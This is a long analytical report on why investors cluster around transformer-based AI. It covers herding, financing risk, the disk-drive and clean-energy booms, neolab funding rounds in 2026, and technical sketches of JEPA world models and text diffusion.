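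If investors have such weak information, each has more reason to copy the others, but copying is also more likely to lead the whole group to the wrong choice. When each investor's own information is right 55% of the time, a cascade is wrong 43% of the time. But Knicker and colleagues measured success by how much a company raised in its next round compared with the current one, so a startup counted as successful if other investors liked it. The random companies also came from the same industry and had venture backing, so the study doesn't test whether investors are right to prefer AI, or whether they were right about the companies they turned down.

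### The disk-drive boom

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, makers of small computers began to use Winchester drives, a type of sealed hard disk. Industry sales rose from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, according to Gompers and Lerner. Novel Investor's *Speculative Market Myopia*, which draws on a Harvard Business School study, reports that venture capitalists funded 43 manufacturers of these drives between 1977 and 1984. It also reports that by mid-1983 the stock market valued just twelve of them at more than $5 billion in total, nearly four times the industry's sales that year. Gompers and Lerner count only nineteen venture-backed companies, but over a shorter period.

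In that study, *Capital Market Myopia*, Stevenson and Sahlman (1985) argue that each investment seemed sensible on its own but that together they were a "prescription for disaster". Gompers and Lerner suggest that investors sometimes value a company as if it were the only one in its market. For example, a manufacturer that expects to win 10% of a fast-growing market may deserve a high price, but 43 manufacturers can't win 10% each. Investors could have seen the problem without private information by counting the competitors and adding up their forecasts, and Stevenson and Sahlman say they should have seen it coming.

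Growth then slowed and manufacturers cut their prices. Sales had grown 320% a year from 1981 to 1984 but were expected to grow only 26% in 1985, according to a November 1985 article on the CNNMoney website. The average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984. Many private manufacturers shut down, and venture capitalists became very reluctant to fund computer hardware companies, even those unrelated to disk drives.

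The technology itself did very well. According to the Computer History Museum's *1996: HDD shipments exceed 100 million units/year*, the industry was shipping more than 100 million drives a year by 1996, even though the number of manufacturers fell from over 90 in 1985 to under 20 by the end of the century. Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000) found in *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength* that the few surviving startups dominated the world market alongside IBM.

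Disk-drive investors were right about the technology but wrong about how many companies could make money from it. AI investors could make the same mistake, so large losses at the frontier labs would not prove that transformers were a poor choice. In some ways, the comparison fits neolabs better than frontier labs. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, about as many as there were venture-backed drive manufacturers, and each needs a large share of a future market to justify its valuation. But neolabs are trying a range of approaches, so if most fail, researchers will have learned more from them than from dozens of similar disk drives.

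### Shared evidence or imitation?

The simplest explanation for the consensus is that transformers work. OpenAI scaled them up through GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 when many people doubted the approach, and each model did more than the one before. Radical Ventures says that OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. A careful investor who knew nothing of other investors' decisions could look at those results and choose the same companies.

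The timing supports this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and about forty times as much in the first half of 2026. Most of the money therefore came after the public could use the products. In a pure cascade, investors would have rushed in after the first few deals, whatever the technology could do.

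Researchers also moved to transformers before most of the money arrived, and had largely abandoned recurrent networks by 2022. Many could compare the designs directly and had no venture fund to worry about. Researchers can follow fashions too, but their move makes it less likely that investors alone created the consensus.

Neolab funding looks more like imitation. Until early 2024, investors put less than $1 billion a quarter into model developers outside the frontier labs. According to Radical, the increase began with Safe Superintelligence, which had no product for investors to judge. Funding was recently doubling every two quarters. Investors may have been reacting to the frontier labs' revenue, but that revenue is little evidence of whether a particular new approach will work. Whether or not investors are copying one another, they have started to put some money into alternatives.

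Investors' reactions to bad news are another test, since a cascade should collapse easily. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in early 2025, an Axios writer suggested it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet heavily on frontier labs. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic released much better models, their revenue grew enormously, and investors gave them more money. We would expect this if investors had real evidence. But DeepSeek's model was also a transformer, so the episode tested investors' faith in particular companies far more than their faith in the architecture.

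The best evidence of why investors converge would be the memos that venture firms write before they invest. If the memos showed that many firms had serious doubts about transformers but invested because others had, that would point to a cascade or to concern about reputation. If they showed that firms had reached the same conclusion from separate technical tests, the agreement would be much stronger evidence that transformers are a good bet. Firms keep these memos private, so outsiders can't check.

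Returns will eventually help show whether investors paid too much, but not whether another architecture would have done better. Small experiments such as Olmo Hybrid already give some reason to think one could have. Investors have good evidence for backing transformers but much weaker evidence for neglecting the alternatives, which have never had a comparable budget.

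## Why unusual designs depend on future funding

An investor may think an unusual AI design is worth testing and still refuse to fund the test. The startup will probably need more money later, and if nobody provides it, the first investor can lose the whole investment even when the early results are good. Venture capitalists use the term "financing risk" for the chance that a sound project fails because later investors do not fund its next stage. An investor who worries about this is not copying other investors and may be quite confident that the technology is promising.

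In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) modeled how financing risk affects which startups get money. They found that it does the most harm to experimental projects, and that very new technologies may need an investment boom to get started.

### The option to stop

Venture investors usually pay for a startup in stages, so that they can stop if the early results are bad. Suppose that testing a new architecture takes two stages. The first costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, the second costs $90 million and returns $250 million. If the second-stage money is certain to arrive, the project's expected value in millions of dollars is:

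0.1 × (250 − 90) − 10 = 6

If the second-stage money arrives only with probability q, the expected value is:

0.1 × q × (250 − 90) − 10 = 16q − 10

That gives an expected gain of 4.4 if follow-on money is 90% likely and an expected loss of 2 if it is 50% likely. The project breaks even at 62.5%. The technology is equally good in every case, and only the investor's forecast of whether others will fund it changes.

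Raising all $100 million at the start would protect the company against losing later funding, but it would probably then spend the remaining $90 million even if the first stage failed, because founders like to keep going. In millions of dollars, the expected value would be 0.1 × 250 − 100, a loss of 75.

In principle, a contract could release the money only if the technology works. Venture contracts sometimes tie payments to milestones, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that these rarely cover more than one future round, and that milestones are hard to define for a very new technology. They assume that a court can't reliably tell a failed project from one that has merely become hard to fund.

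Protecting a more predictable project takes much less money. The table also includes a hypothetical familiar design with the same costs, an 80% chance of passing the first stage and a return of $150 million.

| Expected value, $ million | Follow-on money 90% likely | Follow-on money 50% likely | All $100 million committed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual design | 4.4 | −2 | −75 |
| Familiar design | 33.2 | 14 | 20 |

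When later funding is doubtful, investors can provide all the money for the familiar design at the start and still expect a profit. This doesn't work for the unusual design, because most of its value comes from the chance to stop early. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf make the same comparison between a coal power plant, which investors can finance in full at the start, and a new type of biofuel plant, whose developers must first raise money for a pilot plant and then for a demonstration plant.

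### How the fear becomes self-fulfilling

This example has a gap. The second stage costs 90 and returns 250, so anyone who sees the first stage succeed should want to fund it, whatever other investors do. If investors are rational, the fear that nobody will pay is wrong. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that the fear can be correct only if scarce funding also reduces what the startup is worth today.

In their model, this happens through the price a larger company pays for the startup. A startup that can't raise money elsewhere has to accept a lower offer. Funding worries could also lower a startup's value in other ways, for example if employees leave or customers delay purchases.

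An example from their paper shows the effect. Each round of funding costs 100. By the next period, the startup has a 50% chance of being bought, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing another round. A buyer pays 300 when funding is plentiful and 100 when it is scarce. Good and bad funding markets each have an 80% chance of continuing into the next period, and investors require a 10% return. Their formula then gives the following values for funding the startup now, after subtracting the cost.

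| What investors expect of later investors | Market today | Value of funding the startup |
|---|---|---|
| They will fund it in any market | Good or bad | 50 |
| They will fund it only in a good market | Good | 23 |
| They will fund it only in a bad market's absence | Bad | −35 |

The last two rows both depend on the expectation that money will arrive only in good markets. In a bad market, the expected sale price is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140. A 50% chance of receiving that is worth 70, or about 64 after discounting, and the chance that the market recovers in time for another round adds about 1. The investor would pay 100 for something worth about 65, so refusing is rational.

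A startup that is neither very strong nor very weak is worth funding in a bad market only if enough investors keep paying. Investors therefore keep paying if they expect one another to, and withdraw if they expect one another to withdraw, so either expectation proves correct if enough of them hold it. Very strong startups get money either way, and very weak ones never do.

A richer investor doesn't automatically solve this. Someone with enough money for two rounds still has to decide whether to pay for the second, and in a bad market it is a losing investment for them too. Even money for ten rounds doesn't help unless the investor commits to spending it. The exception is an investor who never needs to raise money from the market again. If each round costs 100 and the return is 10% per period, a fund of 1,000 earns enough each period to pay for the next round. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore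 expect research inside large, profitable companies to be steadier than research at startups.

### Do booms widen the range of designs?

If follow-on funding becomes more likely, projects like the unusual design above become worth starting, so the model predicts that investors fund a wider range of ideas in a boom. More of those startups should fail, but the ones that succeed should do better. If booms simply led investors to fund worse companies, the successful ones should do worse too.

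Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this on 12,285 US startups that first received early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. They followed the companies through 2010 and measured how active the funding market was by counting the other startups first funded in the same quarter. The table compares the busier half of the quarters with the quieter half.

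| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Startups that listed on a stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that listed. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as industry, company age and the amount raised. For values at listing, they also compared companies that listed in the same year, so high stock prices in some years don't explain the result. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (75th) raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35% and the value at listing by $54 million.

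Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's own choices in hot and cold markets to check whether inexperienced investors rushing into a boom had caused the failures while experienced ones found the successes. The same investors backed riskier companies in hot markets, but only the experienced ones clearly had bigger successes when they did.

New technologies might also be risky and attract money without the money itself changing what investors choose. The researchers therefore looked at increases in venture funding five to eight quarters after buyout funds had raised money successfully. Pension funds and endowments often set one budget for both kinds of fund, so some of this money reaches startups for reasons unrelated to new technology. For these increases, the effect on bankruptcy was about the same, and the effect on value at listing was roughly twice as large. This is fairly good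 evidence that plentiful money changes investors' choices, unless something else, such as general optimism, affects both buyout fundraising and the kinds of startups founded two years later.

The internet boom accounts for part of the bankruptcy result. When startups first funded in 1998–2000 were excluded, the effect on bankruptcy fell by more than half, while the effect on value at listing hardly changed. An earlier draft, *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2011), found the same general pattern using a different database and method of isolating the supply of money.

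Patents are a limited measure of novelty, since a startup can file many of them on a conventional design. The study also has no patent data for the roughly 90% of startups that never went public. Even so, its results are some evidence that booms are not pure waste.

Evidence from the 1930s also supports this. *Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014) describes a study of American companies in counties where many banks had suspended business during the Depression. In industries that needed a lot of capital, but not in others, these companies produced fewer patents and moved from experimental work towards small improvements. Most recovered quickly, but even decades later, inventors cited their patents from the period less often.

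### The clean-energy boom and bust

Clean energy shows what can happen to unusual designs when investors leave. Venture firms began investing heavily in 2006, when fuel prices were rising, governments were offering subsidies and several solar companies had recently listed at high valuations. Total first-round funding grew from $123 million for 16 companies in 2006 to nearly $1 billion for over 100 companies in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley Cleantech Don't Mix*.

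Some of the money went to solar panels that didn't use silicon, the standard material. Nanosolar, Solyndra and Miasolé made cells from a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, known as CIGS. Thin films were expected to be light, flexible and cheap to process. Solyndra put its films on cylindrical tubes instead of flat panels.

Conventional solar panels use crystalline silicon, so their manufacturers could borrow well-tested methods from the chip industry. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, report that the CIGS companies struggled to match the scale of silicon production. Chinese manufacturers then built so much capacity that panel prices plunged. The startups had to perfect a new technology and build factories for it while competing with a product that kept getting cheaper. Solyndra, one of these startups, went bankrupt despite about $500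 million in federal loan guarantees.

Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Gaddy and colleagues also estimated how much investors in companies' first major funding rounds got back.

| Type of clean-energy company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |
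| Software | about $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other | $0.20 |

Companies with new materials and processes, including the CIGS manufacturers, lost these investors the most money in total, over $600 million. But novelty can't fully explain the losses, because companies that used proven technology also lost three-quarters of what investors gave them.

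The estimates rely on public data with many gaps. Gaddy and colleagues assumed, for instance, that first-round investors owned 12% of a company when it was sold or went public. They also counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money or finding a buyer. This rule is reasonable for an investor, but it means that a company with sound technology and no funding looks the same in the data as one whose technology failed.

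Financing risk was only part of the problem. The financial crisis made it harder to raise money for factories, as the model would predict, but cheap silicon also reduced the value of success. If the return in the two-stage example falls from 250 to 150, the project loses 4 on average even when follow-on money is certain. Investors who abandoned CIGS for that reason were responding to the technology's prospects rather than to fears that others would stop funding it.

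Clean-energy startups also had few potential buyers. Kerr and Nanda contrast them with biotech startups, which are also slow and expensive. A biotech company can run one experiment that raises a drug's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, then sell the drug to a pharmaceutical company that will pay for the remaining trials. Patents protect the drug, and the buyer can check the science. Utilities and industrial companies rarely bought unfinished energy technologies, so a startup that ran out of venture money often had no other source of funding.

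As the losses grew, investors left the unusual designs first. *Venture capital troubles in clean energy* (Global Venturing, 2010) describes research by Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda, according to which investors were already moving from radical ways of producing energy towards efficiency, software, storage and transport. Gaddy and colleagues found that first funding rounds for new companies fell sharply from 2010 and that the remaining money shifted towards software and project finance. Some hardware companies became software companies. The number of clean-energy companies founded each year fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013.

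### Applying the model to AI architectures

This model of funding fits best when an architecture shows its advantages only at very large scale. A startup might need one round of funding for small models, another for a medium-sized one, and a third, of hundreds of millions of dollars, for one that can compete with the leaders. Each extra round adds risk. If a startup needs five more rounds and each is 90% likely to arrive, the chance of getting all five is only 59%.

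An AI startup's value also depends on whether people expect it to survive. Much of that value lies in its researchers, who can leave for a frontier lab if they doubt the startup will raise its next funding round. A large company that wants the team can then offer less. Investors' doubts could therefore become self-fulfilling, much as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe.

A boom in AI funding helps an unusual architecture only if investors expect some of the later money to reach it. The large share going to OpenAI and Anthropic does little to reassure an investor considering a startup trying to replace attention. A few neolabs have raised a billion dollars or more at once, which protects them from a downturn but leaves their investors less able to stop funding them.

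The comparison with solar factories is weaker where small experiments are informative. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, give the example of an $11 million project with a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. It loses $1 million on average. Now suppose that an experiment can show whether the chance is really 10% or zero, with a 10% probability of the good result. The experiment is worth up to:

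0.1 × (0.1 × 1,000 − 11) = $8.9 million

If the good result raised the chance of success only to 5%, the experiment would be worth at most $3.9 million, and a test that revealed no information would have no value. Cheap tests also let investors fund expensive projects. If the original experiment cost $5.5 million, they could afford a second stage of up to $45 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point to nuclear startups, which can now simulate a reactor core on a computer before anyone pays as much as $4 billion for a test reactor.

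AI researchers can do something similar with small models, as in the Olmo Hybrid and LeWorldModel experiments. They can also train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power. These experiments cost much less than a factory, but an advantage found in a small model may shrink or disappear in one a hundred times larger.

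Large companies are another exception. Alphabet and Meta can pay for every stage from their own profits, so financing risk can't explain why they would neglect a promising architecture. An AI design can also remain useful after the startup that developed it fails. If the researchers publish their work, a frontier lab can add the new layers to its next model, whereas a solar company's factory and manufacturing experience are harder to pass on.

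Financing risk is therefore a convincing reason for startups to avoid some architectures, but not for the whole industry to avoid all of them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors favour fields where experiments are cheap, even if other fields need new ideas more. In AI, that would favour architectures that look better in small, quick tests. A design that mainly made very capable models easier to control would be at a disadvantage, because investors might have to pay for a very capable model to test whether it worked.

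## Which alternative architectures have been funded

Neolabs have often started with a billion dollars or more, according to Radical Ventures, even though financing risk should make investors wary of startups that need several large rounds before anyone knows whether their ideas work. Since the start of 2025, 13 model developers in North America and Europe other than the frontier labs have raised at least $1 billion in one round, and eight of them were neolabs.

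Investors are willing to back companies that disagree with the leading AI developers. But most of the companies they back disagree about how to train a model or what to train it on, and several of the best known still use transformers.

### Six companies that raised money in 2026

AMI Labs is the Paris startup of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Its *Official launch* (2026) reports a first round of $1.03 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives the same figure. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, runs Discovery Loop. His *Our Seed Round* (2026) announced a first round of $1.2 billion, which BNN Bloomberg (2026) also reported.

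The figure for World Labs, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's startup, comes from *World model instead of LLM* (heise online). The other figures come from *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) for Adaption Labs, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) for Mirendil, and *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) for Noeri.

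| Company | Raised | Date | Backers include | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | about $1 billion | February 2026 | NEA, Radical Ventures, Nvidia | Models that generate and simulate 3D scenes |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | February 2026 | Emergence Capital, Mozilla Ventures | Models that adapt to each task as they answer |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Samsung | World models that predict abstract states |
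| Mirendil | $200 million, then $1 billion | June and November 2026 | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake, Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Nvidia | General research on advanced AI |
| Noeri | $110 million | November 2026 | Menlo, Nvidia | Self-improving AI |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | December 2026 | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Kleiner Perkins, Alphabet | Agents that improve models and infrastructure |

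Together, the six raised about $4.6 billion. That is a lot for companies this young, but only 7% of what Anthropic raised in a single round in May.

### What the companies change

The next table sorts ten companies by what they do differently from a standard language model developer. A company in the middle group may also use a new architecture, but its approach doesn't require one.

| Company | Main departure | Group |
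|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | Replaces most attention layers with short convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens | Architecture |
| AMI Labs | Predicts abstract states instead of words or pixels | Training, data or use |
| World Labs | Trains on images, video and 3D as well as text | Training, data or use |
| Inception Labs | Writes many tokens at once by diffusion | Training, data or use |
| Logical Intelligence | Searches for the whole answer with the lowest energy | Training, data or use |
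| Ineffable Intelligence | Relies on reinforcement learning instead of fixed data | Training, data or use |
| Reflection | Relies on reinforcement learning | Training, data or use |
| Adaption Labs | Adjusts a model's behaviour when it answers | Training, data or use |
| Discovery Loop | Uses agents to improve its own models | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | Has announced a goal but no technical plan | Unclear |

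World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's newest model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". The company reports that Atlas improves with more computing power and expects this to continue. World Labs has therefore kept both the transformer and the belief in scale that made transformers dominant.

Adaption Labs is an example of how loosely people use the word "architecture". Kahn counts it among the neolabs pursuing new architectures, and its co-founder Sara Hooker says existing ones are reaching saturation. But the methods she describes leave the main model in place. One picks a small add-on model to suit each question, and another changes the probabilities used to choose each word. Radical Ventures lists Adaption under continual learning, which it defines as updating a model's weights during use, although Hooker's stated aim is to adapt a model without changing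 its weights.

Discovery Loop is harder to classify because its agents might discover a replacement for attention or spend years making transformers slightly better. Dean says the agents have completed more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on the company's models and infrastructure, but didn't say in the announcement what kind of network the models use.

Liquid AI is almost the only company in the first group. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) describes another, the Tokyo company Sakana AI, as applying nature-inspired methods to model architecture. Joshi, Faulkner and their colleagues work for NEA, a venture firm that has invested in both Sakana and World Labs.

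### How a model predicts abstract states

LeCun has long promoted the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as a way to build world models. Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a training method. A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including unpredictable details that don't matter, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts only a compact description of what comes next, which can omit those details.

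LeWorldModel, the small model by Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, has two parts. An encoder turns the current camera image oₜ into a vector zₜ. A predictor takes that vector and an action aₜ, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the vector for the next image:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the vector that the encoder produces from the real next image. On its own, that goal has a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, every prediction is perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and it has made JEPAs hard to train. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

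loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The software calculates SIGReg by projecting a batch of vectors Z onto 1,024 random directions and testing whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. Identical vectors receive a large penalty because they all land on the same point instead of spreading into a bell curve. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

To plan, the software encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, measures how far each one ends from the goal, and generates new sequences similar to the best ones. The robot carries out the first few actions, and then the software plans again, because small prediction errors add up over a long sequence.

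Both parts of LeWorldModel are transformers. The encoder is a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, and the predictor has six layers and about 10 million parameters. LeCun's best-known alternative to language models therefore changes what the network predicts but can still be built from transformers.

### How well JEPAs work

Planning with abstract states is much faster than planning with pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC, a larger JEPA for robots, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Sixteen seconds is still too slow for most physical work.

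*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results on control tasks. Its model has about 17 million parameters and learns to predict the next state and propose actions at the same time, so that planning can start from sensible actions instead of random ones. The table compares the model with LeWorldModel in simulation.

| | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
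| Success on "Transport", one of the ten | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| Average success on four tasks with the goal 100 steps away | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Plans per second | 1.6 | 52.5 |

This is fast progress, since the two papers appeared about seven months apart. It also shows how limited the earlier model was, and the new one still fails more than half the time on the longer tasks. Nobody would give these tasks to a language model, so the results are weak evidence about whether JEPAs could replace one.

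*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) tests whether models trained on text arrange their vectors in the same way as models trained on images. If they do, two photographs with similar vectors in an image model should have captions with similar vectors in a text model. Balestriero and LeCun are both affiliated with AMI.

Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA on pairs of texts that describe the same scene and compared it with next-token prediction on the same texts. The JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to match an image model as closely as next-token prediction did with 900 million. A JEPA with 109 million parameters also beat every language model they tested, including one with 72 billion.

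*Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a JEPA of the same size, trained only on Wikipedia, beat language models with up to 284 billion parameters.

However, the test is narrow. It measures how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. The JEPA in the first paper scored 0.184 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.154, so in both cases the two models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. A model can score well without being able to write code or answer a question. In *Platonic Reasoning*, an ordinary language model still produces the answers, using descriptions from the JEPA. So far, these results make JEPAs look more like a useful addition to language models than a substitute for them.

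### How text diffusion works

Inception Labs wants to replace the usual way of writing text, one token at a time. In a common form of text diffusion, the training software picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token in a passage with that probability. The network learns to fill in the gaps by minimising:

L = E[ (1/t) Σ −log p(xᵢ | partly masked text) ]

The sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ, and E is the average over passages and masking rates. Dividing by t prevents lightly masked passages from counting less just because they have fewer hidden tokens.

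To write an answer, the software starts with a block of masked tokens. The network predicts all of them at once, and the software keeps the most probable predictions. It then runs the network again to fill in the remaining masked tokens, using the kept tokens as context.

An ordinary language model needs 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model that settled 20 tokens in each pass would need 50. The diffusion model would do more arithmetic overall, because each pass covers the whole answer, but it could still finish much sooner. A chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and Radical Ventures gives this bottleneck as the main reason for trying diffusion. Diffusion's advantage shrinks when a server writes answers for many users at once, because the server can then fetch the weights once and use them for every user's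 answer.

Writing several tokens at once can also cause mistakes. Suppose the next two words could equally well be "Hong Kong" or "New York". If the software picks both words independently in the same pass, it will write "Hong York" or "New Kong" half the time. Picking them in separate passes avoids this but takes longer.

Diffusion models can therefore trade quality for speed, so a fair comparison with an ordinary language model has to measure both. Their speed could be enough for a profitable business in code completion or voice assistants, where people notice delays, even if the models never match the best language models on difficult problems.

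Larger companies can also adopt diffusion easily by converting a language model they already have, as Google did with Gemma. Inception could therefore be right about diffusion and still lose the market to Google.

### Who pays for the neolabs

Nvidia, the most active investor in model developers, backed four of the six companies that raised money in 2026: World Labs, AMI, Mirendil and Noeri. It has less reason than a frontier lab to care which approach wins, as long as the winner buys its chips. Google or its parent Alphabet backed two, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, whose chief executives both used to work at Google. Investing gives Alphabet a share in ideas its former researchers are pursuing elsewhere.

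Large suppliers matter because money alone doesn't guarantee computing power. According to Radical Ventures, neolabs now have more trouble securing several years of guaranteed computing capacity than raising capital. Many therefore bring in cloud companies that promise capacity, or make agreements with Nvidia for a fixed allocation of chips. A startup without such a deal could raise a billion dollars and still fall behind one that raised less.

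Most neolabs have no product when they first raise money, so investors judge the founders instead. AMI was less than three months old when investors valued it at $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. It had twelve employees, according to a New York Times report cited by heise online, so the valuation was about $290 million per employee. In Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*, the head of one of AMI's lead investors says his firm looks for "founders who can deliver at the highest level".

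These founders are closely connected. More than 40 of them came from Google DeepMind, more than the combined total from the other three frontier labs in Radical's count. Some also invest in one another's companies. LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who run competing world-model companies, both put their own money into Discovery Loop, according to Dean.

It is reasonable to back famous researchers, who know which experiments failed inside the big labs and can recruit people who would ignore an unknown startup. But investors who choose this way will mostly fund ideas that famous researchers already like. An unknown team with a good idea for a new architecture would find it much harder to get funding.

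### What has happened to the neolabs so far

Most of these companies are too young to have succeeded or failed. World Labs is furthest along with a product. It introduced Atlas in September 2026 and released it to developers in November, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

AMI was still in a "research and building phase" in September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. Its first official partner was Nabla, which makes software for doctors. AMI co-founder Alex LeBrun used to run Nabla, so the partnership is weak evidence that outside customers want the technology.

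Discovery Loop has 43 employees and has shared early results with a few companies. Dean says it is at least ten times as productive per person as other organisations he has seen, but doesn't say how he measured this.

Reflection seems to be moving towards a more conventional business. Radical Ventures cites it as a lab that bets on reinforcement learning, while Joshi and colleagues call it a "sovereign AI provider", a supplier of models to governments that want control over their own AI. It is due to provide models to US national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science. Such a contract pays for computing power, but the customer probably wants a reliable model more than an unusual one.

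The clearest successful exit is Prior Labs, which builds models for data tables such as spreadsheets. The software company SAP acquired it in May 2026 and committed more than €1 billion, according to Joshi and colleagues. General language models handle this kind of data poorly, so the deal encourages founders to specialise more than to compete with language models directly.

Frontier labs have overtaken some earlier challengers. Radical Ventures gives the example of Magic and Poolside, two startups that build AI for programming and now compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It also warns that startups have few potential buyers left, because most of the big cloud companies have already chosen partners.

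### Has the market tested the alternatives?

There is a good case that investors have begun to fund alternative architectures on a scale large enough to test them. The $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised before ChatGPT was enough to show that scaling transformers worked. AMI, Yann LeCun's startup, raised about a fifth of that in its first round. If its approach of predicting abstract states improves with scale as quickly as LeCun hopes, AMI should be able to produce strong evidence of this before the money runs out.

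Some investors also openly reject the consensus. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, who has backed a world-model startup, expects "many different types of models with many different philosophies and architectures", according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026).

But the cost of competing has risen since OpenAI started. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so if AMI spends half of its $1.03 billion on computing, it could afford perhaps one or two attempts. Transformers have had nine years of improvements from thousands of researchers, so a first large model of a different kind could easily do worse even if the idea behind it were better.

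The bets are also rather similar. After World Labs and AMI raised their money, more founders pitched investors on world models. Dream Labs was seeking tens of millions of dollars and One World AI about $100 million, according to The Information. Noeri and Discovery Loop are working on AI that improves itself, as are at least two other neolabs on Radical's list. This looks like the crowding seen in disk drives.

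These companies are less similar than their shared labels suggest. In an essay quoted by Fortune, Li divides world models into renderers, which produce realistic images; simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a world; and planners, which predict what a robot should do. World Labs' Atlas generates images and 3D scenes, while LeCun thinks predicting pixels is mostly wasted effort. World Labs could do very well while LeCun's company fails, or the reverse.

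Investors have another reason to avoid funding new architectures in particular. Joshi and colleagues argue that competitors have copied every architectural advance of the last three years into models with public weights. They therefore advise neolabs to rely on assets that are harder to copy, such as specialised data, training environments and ways to check a model's answers. An investor who accepts this argument could believe a better architecture exists and still refuse to fund the search, because competitors would soon use the result for free.

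The money raised so far is good evidence that well-known researchers can get funding to challenge the usual ways of training AI, but much weaker evidence that investors will pay to replace the transformer. If AMI and World Labs both fail, investors may conclude that world models were a bad investment, but they will have learned almost nothing about architectures that don't use attention.

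## How chips, software and contracts favour the existing architecture

A startup with a better architecture would still have to run it on chips, software and data centres that other companies bought with transformers in mind. Economists call it lock-in when earlier adoption makes it too costly to switch to another technology, even a better one. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $900 billion through 2045, mostly on computing. Whether this kind of spending ties AI to the transformer depends on what it buys, because a building with a good power supply can house any kind of model, but some new chips can run only one kind.

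### How early luck can pick a winner

The standard model of lock-in comes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had worked out most of it in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A (type R) and half prefer B (type S). Each adopter picks whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it.

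| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

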